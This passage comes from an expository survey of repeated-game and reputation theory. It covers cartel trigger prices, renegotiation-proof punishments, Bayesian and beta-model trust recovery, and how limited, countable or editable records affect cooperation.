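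Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, applied this reasoning to cartels. In their model, firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price also depends on random changes in demand, so a low price may mean that a firm cheated or only that demand fell.

The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, every firm raises its output to the level it would choose without a cartel, keeps it there for a fixed number of periods, and then returns to the restricted level. A firm that secretly produces more during normal times earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these two effects balance, so no firm gains by cheating. The values in the last column above come from Green and Porter's formula for a firm's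 expected profit, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in place of profits.

Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Every firm knows that nobody cheated, since cheating did not pay, so a low price never makes it think worse of its rivals. The firms have to fight anyway, because each would have reason to overproduce if they ignored low prices. The cartel may also have to accept less than the full monopoly profit even in good times, because a less ambitious agreement is less tempting to break and needs fewer or shorter price wars.

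An outsider who saw only prices could mistake such an episode for a broken cartel. Green and Porter used the model to argue against the view that recurrent price wars show collusion repeatedly failing. Likewise, a spell of non-cooperation in a partnership is not in itself evidence of a breach or of lost trust.

Short punishments did best in the table because the rate of false alarms was fixed, but cartel members can also choose how bad the evidence must be before they punish. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) studied the best arrangement, and *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a blog post, quotes Pearce's later explanation of it. Punishing mildly after a wide range of prices is generally less efficient than punishing severely after a narrow one, because the wider range distinguishes less well between good and bad behaviour. The best arrangement needs only two modes of conduct, so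 cartel members need to remember only which one they are in.

### Would the players carry out the punishment?

Subgame perfection ensures that no player wants to abandon a punishment alone, but both might want to abandon it together. After a breach under grim trigger, each player gets 1 per period forever and would prefer the 3 from mutual cooperation. The victim could propose to forget the breach and cooperate again. But if both players expect such a proposal to succeed, the threat of punishment no longer deters them.

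*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) illustrates the problem with a game that two players play twice. They can coordinate on A, B or C, which give each player 4, 3 and 1 respectively. B and C are equilibria of the game played once, but a player can gain 1 by deviating from A. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain A in the first round by agreeing to play B in the second if both comply and C if someone deviates. But if they can talk between the rounds, they will choose B even after a deviation, since both prefer it to C. Because they can forgive in this way, deviating from A goes unpunished, and the best they can do is play B twice. This gives each player a total of 6 instead of 7, before discounting.

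In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin looked for punishments that would survive renegotiation. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no history leads to a continuation that is worse for both players than another continuation of the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails this test, as does mutual defection for a fixed period, because both players would rather skip the punishment.

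In their solution for the prisoner's dilemma, the offender compensates the victim after a breach by cooperating while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. With the payoffs used here, one period of this punishment lowers the offender's payoff by 3, so it deters a breach if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. The victim has no reason to cancel the punishment because it gives them 5 instead of 3. The offender accepts it because refusing would earn 1 now but restart the punishment. Van Damme showed that cooperation in this game can survive renegotiation, at exactly the same discount factors as without renegotiation. This corrected a claim in early notes on the subject, and Farrell and Maskin accepted the correction in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989).

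The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually easy case because one player can profit from punishing the other. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that choose quantities, full collusion survives only if each firm gets more than a ninth of the joint profit. If the firms choose prices, each needs almost a third. *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a faulty step in the proof of the general conditions by making those conditions slightly stricter. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that efficient cooperation is still possible in nearly all two-player games if the players are patient enough.

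Weak renegotiation-proofness still allows permanent defection in some cases. An equilibrium in which both players always defect, whatever happens, passes the test because it contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also compares an equilibrium with other weakly renegotiation-proof ones. This excludes permanent mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma when players are patient. But in some games, including the one with price-setting firms, no equilibrium passes the stronger test when players are very patient.

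Other theorists question whether players could renegotiate so freely. In de Marzo's version, which Farrell and Maskin summarise, any player can insist at any time on returning to the original plan. Asheim adds that offering to overlook a breach may be risky, because the other player can pretend to accept, cheat, and then demand a return to the original plan, under which this second breach goes unpunished. A player who fears this may prefer the punishment. The theorists disagree about what players can credibly agree to after a breach, which cannot be resolved from the payoffs alone.

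### Probation instead of termination

Besides mutual defection, players can punish a violation by ending the relationship or putting the offender on probation. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) compares these two punishments. In each period, a sender, such as a firm, tells the truth or deceives, and a receiver, such as a regulator, trusts the sender or pays for an inspection. Everyone sees whether the receiver inspects, but only an inspection reveals what the sender did. Some senders may be committed to honesty and some receivers to constant vigilance. The receiver inspects when confidence in the sender's honesty is below a threshold, and the sender deceives only when the receiver seems unlikely to be vigilant.

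In the basic version, a detected deception ends the relationship. In the alternative, it leads to a fixed number of periods of compulsory inspection, after which normal dealings resume. Lukyanov concludes that a suitable finite punishment supports the same thresholds for inspection and deception as ending the relationship. If so, a regulator could discipline firms without permanently excluding them.

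The proof does not quite establish this. In the model, a sender whose relationship ends gets nothing afterwards. But the proof's equation for termination gives a caught sender the same future as one whom the receiver trusted, which amounts to a punishment of zero length. If termination does leave the sender with nothing, probation is a weaker threat, so the receiver must inspect more often. In Lukyanov's simplest case, the required probability of inspection with termination is (1 − δ)/δ, or 11 per cent at δ = 0.9. With probation that lasts T periods and then fully restores the sender's prospects, it is (1 − δ)/(δ(1 − δᵀ)), or about 17 per cent for ten periods and 13 per cent for twenty.

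In the model, the receiver also returns to its earlier belief about the sender when probation ends. A sender committed to honesty never deceives, so a single detected deception proves that this sender is not committed to honesty. A receiver who reasoned consistently could resume dealings but could not return to the earlier belief.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Inspection costs also give a player a reason to stop checking. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as checking on a partner less often, rather than as a belief or a score. A player using the paper's trusting strategy starts with tit for tat and pays to check the partner's action every round. Once the player has seen cooperative acts outnumber defections by a set margin, three in most of the calculations, the player cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks at random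 in the others, typically with probability 0.25. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to tit for tat for the rest of the game.

A single lapse by a trusted partner therefore has a 75 per cent chance of going unnoticed and doing no further harm. Perret and colleagues let this strategy compete with unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, ordinary tit for tat and one that earns trust in order to exploit it. In a simulated population of 100 players who tended to copy more successful strategies, adding both the trusting and the exploiting strategy raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at every monitoring cost studied. The benefit was greatest when players made mistakes in 2 to 3 per cent of their actions.

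However, inattention lets an exploiter defect repeatedly before it is caught. The expected number of defections is about four if the checking probability is 0.25, and about 25 in a long game if it is 0.04. This reduction in checking lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in games with less temptation to defect.

Perret and colleagues acknowledge that players in their model cannot regain lost trust. Losing trust therefore causes hysteresis in monitoring, but not necessarily in cooperation. Under tit for tat, a caught partner who accepts one retaliation can return to mutual cooperation, but the other player will check every round from then on. With their usual monitoring cost of a quarter of the reward for mutual cooperation, the checking player's net payoff falls from about 0.94 to 0.75 of that reward. Records of cooperation alone would show a full recovery and omit this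 permanent loss.

### A joint choice

In these models, a breach ends cooperation permanently because of the players' strategies, not the stage game. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger and a two-period punishment both deter defection in the same prisoner's dilemma, but after a breach, players using grim trigger never cooperate again, while those using the two-period punishment resume cooperation in the third period. More generally, the folk theorem shows that if players are patient enough, a repeated game has equilibria with very different patterns of cooperation. Rasmussen concludes that showing a particular behaviour can occur in equilibrium means little. A model in which a breach ends cooperation for good shows that this can happen, but the same game usually also has an equilibrium in which the players forgive.

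Neither player can choose the forgiving equilibrium alone, so to escape permanent defection they have to change their expectations together, by talking or perhaps by restarting with small stakes.

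## Trust as a belief about the partner's hidden character

Besides triggering a punishment, a breach can change the victim's opinion of the violator. A buyer who receives a bad load may conclude that the supplier was never as careful as it seemed. Game theorists model this by assuming that players differ in type and cannot see each other's type. A commitment type follows a fixed rule, such as always working hard, whatever the payoffs. A normal type, or opportunist, chooses whatever maximizes its own payoff. Trust is then the probability that a player assigns to the partner being the commitment type, and it is the state variable through which a past breach affects later play. If everyone sees the same record, this probability is also the partner's reputation.

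### What one violation reveals

Suppose a buyer believes with probability 0.90 that a supplier is reliable. Reliable suppliers send a bad load 2 per cent of the time, by accident, and opportunists do so 50 per cent of the time. After a bad load, Bayes' rule divides the probability of a bad load from a reliable supplier by the probability of a bad load from either type:

0.90 × 0.02 / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.018 / 0.068 = 0.26

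Later changes are easier to follow in odds. The buyer starts at 9 to 1 in favour of reliability. A bad load is 25 times as likely from an opportunist, so it divides the odds by 25. A good load is 1.96 times as likely from a reliable supplier (0.98 against 0.50), so it multiplies them by 1.96. After a bad load, successive good loads raise the belief from 0.26 to 0.41, 0.58, 0.73, 0.84 and 0.91, so the buyer needs five to regain the old level of trust. The buyer would need five whatever the starting belief, because four multiplications by 1.96 are too few to offset a division by 25 and five are enough.

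The asymmetry comes entirely from how informative each load is. A bad load is strong evidence of opportunism because reliable suppliers rarely send one, but a good load is weak evidence of reliability because opportunists send good loads half the time. Explaining the asymmetry therefore doesn't require a psychological bias in the buyer or separate rates for gaining and losing trust. It can also reverse. In a difficult trade where reliable suppliers fail half the time and opportunists fail 98 per cent of the time, a good load would multiply the odds that the supplier is reliable by 25, while a bad one would only about halve them.

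Enough good loads will bring the buyer's belief arbitrarily close to 1, so this counts as slow recovery under the test of perfect behaviour for ever. The order of the loads doesn't matter. After ten loads, one of them bad, the buyer's belief is the same whether the bad load came first or last.

### When recovery is slow or impossible

If reliable suppliers never send bad loads, one bad load proves that the supplier is an opportunist. The buyer's belief that the supplier is reliable falls to zero, and no number of good loads can raise it, because any multiple of zero is zero. This is true hysteresis, but it requires the buyer to be certain that reliable suppliers never slip. If the buyer allows any chance of an honest accident, enough good loads can restore the belief. Nine are enough if reliable suppliers slip once in a thousand loads, and nineteen are enough if they slip once in a million.

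Recovery also slows if opportunists usually behave well, because good behaviour is then only weak evidence that a supplier is reliable. The table keeps the reliable supplier's violation rate at 2 per cent and the starting belief at 0.90.

| How often opportunists violate | Belief after one violation | Good acts needed to regain 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 19 |
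| 5% | 0.78 | 30 |

A violation does less damage in the lower rows, but the damage lasts longer. The worst case for the buyer's trust is an opportunist who cheats freely until caught and then imitates a reliable supplier. Suppose opportunists violate half the time before a breach but only 5 per cent of the time afterwards. The belief falls to 0.26, and the supplier needs 104 good acts to restore it. If opportunists copy reliable suppliers exactly after a breach, the belief stays at 0.26 for ever. If the buyer expects the imitation to continue, it may still resume full orders, because 98 per cent of loads will be good whichever type the supplier is. Distrust of the supplier's character can therefore outlast any effect on cooperation.

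A dishonest partner can also imitate an honest one to prepare for a larger fraud. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before completing the purchase.

### Counting good and bad acts

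Jøsang and Ismail's own method for rating online traders does without types. It treats each partner as having a fixed probability of acting well, which could be anything from 0 to 1. After r good acts and s bad ones, the estimate of that probability is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

In this model, trust is the estimated probability that the next act will be good. After 20 good acts it is 21/22, or 0.955, and one violation lowers it only to 21/23, or 0.913. In the timber example, the probability of a good next load falls from 0.93 to 0.63. Part of the difference comes from the length of the record, since twenty good loads would also reduce the effect of a violation in the two-type model.

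The partner needs 21 more good acts to repair this small loss and return to 0.955. After 200 good acts, a violation lowers the estimate by only 0.005, but regaining the old level takes 201 more good acts. The violation stays in the count, so its effect shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

Jøsang and Ismail also allow for partners who change. Before adding each new act, they multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 keeps the old counts in full, while a factor of 0 keeps only the latest act. With any value below 1, a recent violation counts for more than an old one, so the order of events matters.

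*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) works through an example in which a partner acts well five times and then badly once. Without forgetting, the estimated probability that the partner will act well next falls from 0.86 to 0.75 after the bad act. With a decay factor of 0.5, it falls from 0.75 to just under 0.50, so one bad act roughly cancels five good ones.

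A forgetting factor thus makes a breach more damaging at first, but it also keeps a long history from prolonging the recovery. With a factor of 0.9, the estimate for a partner with a long perfect record settles at 0.917. A violation lowers it to 0.833, and seven good acts repair more than half the loss, whether the record contains a hundred good acts or a thousand. Forgetting also limits trust. ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that strong certainty may be impossible, because old evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives. Under their formula, an estimate with a factor of 0.9 never carries the weight of more than ten observations, although they give the figure as eight in their text.

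### Why opportunists build reputations

In these examples, the opportunist's violation rate is fixed. In a game, opportunists choose how often to violate, and they may behave well to protect a reputation they don't deserve. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) uses this idea to explain why people cooperate in games of known length, where backward induction predicts defection in every round. The paper assumes that player 2 assigns a small probability p to player 1 being able to play only tit for tat. A payoff-maximising player 1 then has a reason to play tit for tat too, because departing from it would reveal their type to player 2. Backward induction would then apply again, and both players would defect in every remaining round.

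With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Kreps and colleagues' formula implies that an ordinary player 1 imitates tit for tat while more than 6/p + 2 rounds remain. If p is 0.05, this threshold is 122 rounds, so in a 1,000-round game the imitation lasts for at least the first 878. The limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects does not depend on the game's length, and Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are higher than necessary. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) reports strong support for this explanation from experiments that varied subjects' ability to build reputations and their beliefs about whether their opponent was irrational or altruistic.

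*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) illustrates the result with a firm that serves a new customer each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

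| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more in the current period, and customers want the expensive product only if they think high effort is more likely than not. If everyone knows the firm is a normal type, a patient firm can average anything between 1 and 2 per period, depending on the equilibrium. But if customers assign a probability of 0.01 to the firm being committed to high effort, and can observe its past actions, the firm can ensure that nearly all of them buy the expensive product.

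To do so, it chooses high effort in every period. A customer who buys the cheap product must have thought the chance of high effort was one half or less. By Bayes' rule, seeing high effort then at least doubles the belief that the firm is committed. Six doublings raise that belief from 0.01 to 0.64, after which customers always buy the expensive product. At most six customers therefore buy the cheap one. Even if they are the first six, the firm's average payoff is 2 × δ⁶, or 1.88 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.9 it is only 1.06, barely more than the firm would earn without a reputation. Fudenberg and Levine show more generally that a sufficiently patient player can get almost as much as it would by publicly committing to the best fixed action, however unlikely others initially think the commitment type is.

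A firm loses this guarantee permanently once customers see it exert low effort, because they then know that it is not committed. They may still buy the expensive product, since at δ = 0.5 or above the ordinary repeated game has an equilibrium with permanent high effort as well as one with permanent low effort. In Kreps and colleagues' game, however, cooperation cannot continue once player 1's type is known, because the players know which round is last.

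The guarantee also fails if distrust keeps customers from seeing what the firm does. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which customers can refuse to buy, and the firm's effort is visible only after a sale. In one equilibrium nobody ever buys, even though customers think the firm may be committed to high effort. The timber buyer who orders only planks has the same problem. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* shows that even when actions are visible, the guaranteed payoff is generally lower if the other player is also long-lived.

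### Why reputations fade under imperfect monitoring

Suppose customers see only whether each product turned out well, and high effort sometimes produces a bad one. A single failure then doesn't prove that the firm is an opportunist, so the firm can repair its reputation. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a normal firm cannot keep a reputation for commitment forever. In every equilibrium, customers eventually become almost certain that the firm is normal.

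The theorem requires that every result can follow every action, and that a long enough run of results reveals how often the firm exerts high effort. Customers must have a single best response to the committed behaviour, and the two together must not be an equilibrium of the stage game. High effort meets this last condition because a firm whose customers buy the expensive product would rather exert low effort.

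Cripps and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose the probability customers assign to the firm being committed settled above zero. Customers would then have stopped learning from results, which is possible only if they expected a normal firm to work as hard as a committed one. They would keep buying the expensive product whatever the latest result. But a normal firm would then make a low effort, because doing so would gain it 1 in each period and hardly damage its reputation. This contradicts what customers expected.

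The temptation to slack persists because a bad result can have little effect on what customers believe about the firm. Suppose high effort produces a good result two thirds of the time and low effort one third, and customers expect a normal firm to make a low effort in 3 per cent of periods. A bad result then lowers a belief of 0.50 that the firm is committed to high effort only to 0.493. If the firm did slack at this rate, the odds in favour of commitment would take about 10,000 periods to fall tenfold. If the expected and actual rates were both 30 per cent, this would take about 107 periods. The reputation declines gradually, so an observer could not identify a single breach that destroyed it.

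The result extends to the timber example, even though the buyer sees every load. Cripps and colleagues note that visible actions are noisy evidence of type if the commitment type sometimes deviates at random, as the reliable supplier does 2 per cent of the time. Occasional accidents therefore make a breach forgivable, but they also prevent an opportunist from passing as reliable indefinitely.

This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee, which concerns the average payoff from the start of the game. For any starting belief, a patient enough firm gets nearly the full value of commitment before its reputation fades. For any fixed discount factor, however, the belief eventually falls too low for the guarantee to apply. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extended the theorem to long-lived partners whose beliefs the firm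 cannot observe, and showed that reputations disappear at a rate that holds across all equilibria of a given game.

Cooperation can still continue under the theorem. Once customers know the firm's type, play approaches an equilibrium of the game without uncertainty, and the quality of monitoring determines which equilibria are possible. If good results follow high effort 90 per cent of the time and low effort 20 per cent of the time, a patient firm can still earn an average payoff of up to 1.86, because customers can punish bad results. If those probabilities are two thirds and one third, the only equilibrium is low effort in every period, so the loss of reputation ends cooperation permanently.

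### Partners who change

All these results assume that a player's type never changes. But a customer who has a bad meal at a favourite restaurant may suspect that the chef has left. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of long-run reputation needs some process that keeps renewing uncertainty about types.

Even a small chance that the supplier's character will change can make a loss of trust temporary instead of permanent. In the earlier case, reliable suppliers never send bad loads and opportunists do so half the time. This version adds a 2 per cent chance each month that new owners take over without the buyer knowing, and a 0.90 probability that any new owner is reliable. After a bad load, the buyer is certain that the supplier was an opportunist, but the belief that next month's supplier is reliable is 0.018 instead of zero. Because it is above zero, good loads can raise it, and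 eight of them bring it back above 0.90.

A forgetting factor allows for such changes only roughly, because it discards old evidence at the same rate whether or not the partner seems to have changed. ElSalamouny and colleagues compare a beta model that uses this factor with a hidden Markov model, in which the partner moves between unseen states according to fixed probabilities. In their example, a mostly cooperative partner has a 1 per cent chance at each step of switching to a state in which 95 per cent of interactions fail. They find that the accuracy of this beta model depends heavily on how stable the partner is.

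Unseen changes in the partner also undermine permanent punishment. Mailath and Samuelson show this with a version of Christopher Phelan's model of governments that betray public trust. In their version, customers can see the firm's effort but not when a new firm replaces the old one. If customers tried to punish low effort by refusing the expensive product forever, the first time they saw high effort again, they would conclude that a committed firm had taken over and start buying again.

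Reputations in this model instead rise and fall repeatedly. Suppose the chance of replacement is 5 per cent a period and half of all new firms are committed. A low effort cuts customers' belief that the firm is committed to 0.025, and successive high efforts raise it to 0.07, 0.16, 0.33 and 0.66. Once it passes one half, a normal firm always makes a low effort, and rebuilding starts again. Customers return before their belief recovers. At δ = 0.9, they buy the expensive product with probability 0.42 immediately after a betrayal, but with certainty after a single high effort. They do so because a normal firm also makes a high effort often enough to make the expensive product worth buying.

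If players are patient enough, replacement can make the value of a reputation permanent. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, derived a minimum payoff that applies after every history, including one that ends in a betrayal. Their formula gives the firm above an average of at least 1.77 out of 2 if its effort is visible, its discount factor is 0.99, the chance of replacement is 1 per cent, and a new firm has a 10 per cent chance of being committed. Replacements must be rare, or customers would learn little about the current firm from its past. But if they are too rare given the firm's patience, customers' belief that the firm is committed can fall so low after a betrayal that rebuilding it is no longer worthwhile.

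## What the record keeps and when it is erased

A new partner has no memory of an earlier breach. A first-time customer can hold last year's fraud against a shop owner only if some record of it survives. The length, detail and reliability of that record therefore limit how long a breach can matter. They also affect whether the breach happens, because an owner who expects the record to disappear has less to lose by cheating.

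### Records of recent conduct

Liu and Skrzypacz (2009), in *Limited Records and Reputation*, studied a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived players, each of whom sees only the long-lived player's last K actions. A breach drops out of view after K periods, so recovery is always possible. But an opportunist may rebuild a good record only to exploit it again.

Mailath's firm, which earns 1 more in any period by choosing low effort, is an example of this when the record keeps only the firm's last effort (K = 1). If six firms in ten are committed to high effort and δ is 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which customers buy the expensive product when the last effort was high, and an opportunist then chooses low effort. The next customer sees the low effort and knows that the firm is an opportunist. With a bad record, the opportunist chooses high effort half the time, and customers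 buy the expensive product with probability 0.44. Once a high effort replaces the low one on the record, the next customer cannot tell the opportunist from a committed firm, and the opportunist chooses low effort again. The opportunist's average payoff is only slightly lower starting from a bad record (1.89) than from a good one (2.00).

With a longer record of K periods, the opportunist needs K good periods in a row to clear a breach. Customers who can still see the breach know they are dealing with an opportunist, yet they trust it more as the breach gets closer to dropping off the record. The opportunist then cheats the first customer who can no longer see the breach. Liu and Skrzypacz call these episodes reputation bubbles. If the opportunist behaved perfectly for ever after a breach, the breach would do harm for at most K periods, but in these equilibria the opportunist never behaves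 perfectly for long.

Whether such cycles occur depends on the seller's costs and on the detail in the record. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, customers see the order of the seller's actions, and good conduct costs the seller more when customers trust it. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2024) reverses both assumptions. Customers see only how many times the seller acted well or badly in the last K periods, and good conduct costs a trusted seller less. In Pei's example, a seller can customise an order or send standard goods, and the buyer can keep the order or return part of it. Customised goods are hard to resell, so customising costs the seller more if the buyer returns some of them.

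Under these assumptions, a seller never profits from exploiting a clean record and restoring it later. If a seller with a clean record and one whose only bad act is about to drop out of view act the same way now, they will have the same record next period, so only their present costs can differ. Customising costs less for the seller whom buyers trust more, so if it is worthwhile to finish restoring a record, it is also worthwhile to keep a clean one.

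Pei also finds that a longer memory can make cheating easier. More buyers see each bad act, but each of them has less reason to punish it. Suppose buyers see the seller's last five acts and keep the whole order if the chance that the goods are customised is at least 0.8. If the seller cheats once every five periods, a typical record shows one bad act, so the buyer puts the chance of another now at about one in five and keeps the order. If buyers saw only the last four acts and the seller cheated once every four periods, the chance would rise to one in four, and buyers would return goods. In this example, a patient seller almost always customises in every equilibrium if buyers see fewer than five past acts. If they see five or more, some equilibria include regular cheating.

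Very unreliable memory removes the incentive to cooperate. The dissertation *Essays on reputation and repeated games* considers customers who learn about randomly chosen past periods and are less likely to hear about older ones. If the chance of hearing about a period falls fast enough as it gets older, the long-lived player always chooses the action with the highest payoff in the current period. In Pei's model, by contrast, the next customer always sees the latest act, and even K = 1 gives a patient seller nearly the full value of commitment.

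### Records that count defections

A record may show that a player defected without showing whether the partner deserved it. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a large population in which players meet at random and see only how many times their partner has defected. Two players cooperate if both have fewer than K defections on record, and otherwise both defect.

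Punishing a bad partner adds a mark to a player's record, just as exploiting a good one does. A mark must therefore reduce future payoffs enough to deter exploitation, but not so much that it deters punishment. Clark and colleagues call the gain from defecting on a cooperator g and the gain from defecting on a defector l, both divided by the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperation then requires g to be less than l. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and l is 0.5, so these records cannot robustly support any cooperation.

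The exact condition for this strategy is stricter: g < l/(1 + l). The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and −4 meet it, because they give g = 0.5 and l = 2.5. As lives become long and errors rare, the share of players who cooperate can reach l/(1 + l), or 71 per cent for these payoffs.

Marks never disappear in this model, and a cooperative act sometimes produces one by mistake. Once a player has K marks, no one cooperates with them again. This is hysteresis for the individual player, but the community can keep cooperating because newcomers arrive with clean records. How much it cooperates depends heavily on K. Suppose players have an 80 per cent chance of surviving each period and 2 per cent of cooperative acts produce a false mark. If one mark is enough for exclusion, the model's equations imply that only 25 per cent of players are in good standing in the long run, because everyone who meets an excluded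 player defects and gets a mark too. If exclusion takes two marks, the share settles at 65 or 99 per cent, depending on where it starts. Setting K too high also fails, because players with few marks can then defect safely until they approach the limit. Clark and colleagues found that letting good acts improve the record would not raise the maximum level of cooperation.

### Records that players can edit

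*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studies players who can change their own records before they meet a new partner. If players can erase entries, those with long enough lives almost never cooperate. A player can always defect, delete the evidence and show the same record next period, so the player's expected future payoff never falls. Only a rise in that payoff can motivate cooperation, and it can rise only by a limited amount.

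The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 illustrate this limit. Suppose players live for 1,000 periods on average and δ is 0.9, including the chance of death. Cooperating lowers a player's current payoff by at least 1, so it must raise the value of the player's future by at least 1/0.9, or 1.11. That value is at least 10, which a player can get by always defecting, and at most 50. It can therefore rise by at most 40, which is enough for no more than 36 acts of cooperation, or less than 4 per cent of the periods in an average life.

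If players can instead add entries but not remove them, the value of their future never rises, because they could add entries today to show any better record they would have tomorrow. If the record is noisy, even players who cooperate must sometimes see that value fall, and long-lived players again almost never cooperate. If the record is accurate, permanent punishment can sustain full cooperation, because nobody can hide a defection.

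Players with lives of intermediate length can sustain some cooperation if they are patient enough and the record is precise enough. With erasable records, this also requires that players gain more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, as they do with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Clark and colleagues needed the opposite condition, a larger gain against a defector, for records that nobody can alter. To judge a record system, a community therefore needs to know both the game its members play and how they might tamper with the record.

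Erasure also makes honest newcomers look suspicious. In Pei (2024), *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, consumers see the sales that a seller has not erased, but not the seller's age. An honest seller always supplies good products and never erases anything. An opportunist can supply a bad product and then erase the record of the sale with little expense or effort, for example by bribing or threatening a reviewer. Consumers therefore can't tell whether a short record belongs to an honest newcomer or to an opportunist who has erased past sales.

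Suppose a seller earns 1 from a good sale to a trusting consumer and 0.5 more from supplying a bad product, erasing the bad sale costs 0.1, and δ is 0.9. An opportunist then earns 0.4 less from a good sale than from a bad sale that it erases. It will make a good sale only if doing so raises the value of its future by at least 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. Since that value cannot exceed 15, the opportunist never builds a record of more than 33 good sales. If sellers last 1,000 periods on average, honest sellers spend only about 3 per cent of their lives with records that short. So even if 90 per cent of sellers were honest, if all opportunists kept clean records, a consumer who saw at most 33 good sales would think the seller only 23 per cent likely to be honest.

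This figure falls towards zero as lifespans grow. Once lifespans are long enough, some opportunists have to reveal themselves early, or consumers would trust no one with a short record. Since these opportunists are willing to reveal themselves for almost nothing, building a reputation cannot be worth much more. Opportunists still have an incentive to build good records, but they gain almost nothing overall. Consumers do about as well as they would if they knew each seller's type.

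Honest sellers could try to make short records less suspicious by hiding part of their own history. An earlier version of *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) shows that whatever disclosure rule honest sellers adopt, a long-lived opportunist cannot earn more than it would if consumers saw no records. Shorter records therefore help long-lived opportunists only when honest sellers are so common that consumers would trust a seller they know nothing about.

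### One mark and one later partner

In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, Li and Lukyanov (2025) reduce the record to a single mark, a stigma, that only one later partner sees. Each player acts twice, first when young with an old partner, then when old with a young one. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects on a cooperator receives a payoff of b and a stigma, while the cooperator loses ℓ, which varies by player between 0 and 1. Honest players cooperate with partners who have a clear record and defect on stigmatised ones. Strategic players maximise their own payoff, so they always defect when old.

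The only open question is what a strategic young player does when the old partner's record is clear. The player cooperates if ℓ is no higher than a cutoff x. Because losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, x is also the share of strategic young players who cooperate in this situation. Let h be the chance that an old partner with a clear record is honest, and q the chance that the player's next partner will cooperate if the player's own record stays clear. Cooperating instead of defecting changes the expected payoff by

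h × (1 − b + bq) − (1 − h) × ℓ.

If the old partner is honest, a player who cooperates gives up b − 1 now but keeps a clear record, which is worth bq later. If the old partner is strategic, a player who cooperates loses ℓ and gains nothing, because defecting on a defector leaves no stigma.

Take b = 3 and an honest share of 0.6. If no strategic young players cooperate, q is 0.6 and a clear record is worth 1.8. That is less than the 2 that cooperation gives up, so none of them has a reason to start. If they all cooperate, a clear record is worth 3, and even a player with ℓ = 1 gains 0.2 by cooperating. Both outcomes are equilibria. In a third, a player whose loss is exactly x is indifferent. Substituting for h and q gives

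0.24x² − 0.56x + 0.12 = 0,

so x is about 0.24. This is a tipping point. If players expect more than 24 per cent of strategic young players to cooperate, their best responses lead step by step to full cooperation, and if they expect fewer, to none. Raising the honest share to 0.65 lowers the tipping point to 0.06, and above two thirds the equilibrium without strategic cooperation disappears.

Li and Lukyanov then let each stigma disappear with some probability before the next match. The table shows the effect for b = 3 and an honest share of 0.6. The last two columns cover all young players, honest and strategic.

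| Chance of clearing a stigma | Tipping cutoff | Young players cooperating, good equilibrium | Young players cooperating, bad equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24 | 100% | 46% |
| 5% | 0.42 | 100% | 46% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 100% | 47% |
| 50% | None | No such equilibrium | 53% |
| 100% | None | No such equilibrium | 60% |

Small amounts of forgiveness don't reduce cooperation if the community starts in the good equilibrium, but they make that equilibrium more fragile. The tipping cutoff reaches 1 when the chance of clearing is one in nine. Beyond that, strategic young players stop cooperating entirely, and cooperation among all young players falls from 100 to 47 per cent. Because the bad equilibrium also exists without clearing, making stigmas permanent again would not restore cooperation, so the forgiveness policy creates hysteresis of its own.

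As clearing becomes certain, cooperation in the bad equilibrium rises to 60 per cent, but only because honest young players no longer recognise past cheats and cooperate with them, which lets the cheats exploit them. Strategic young players still never cooperate.

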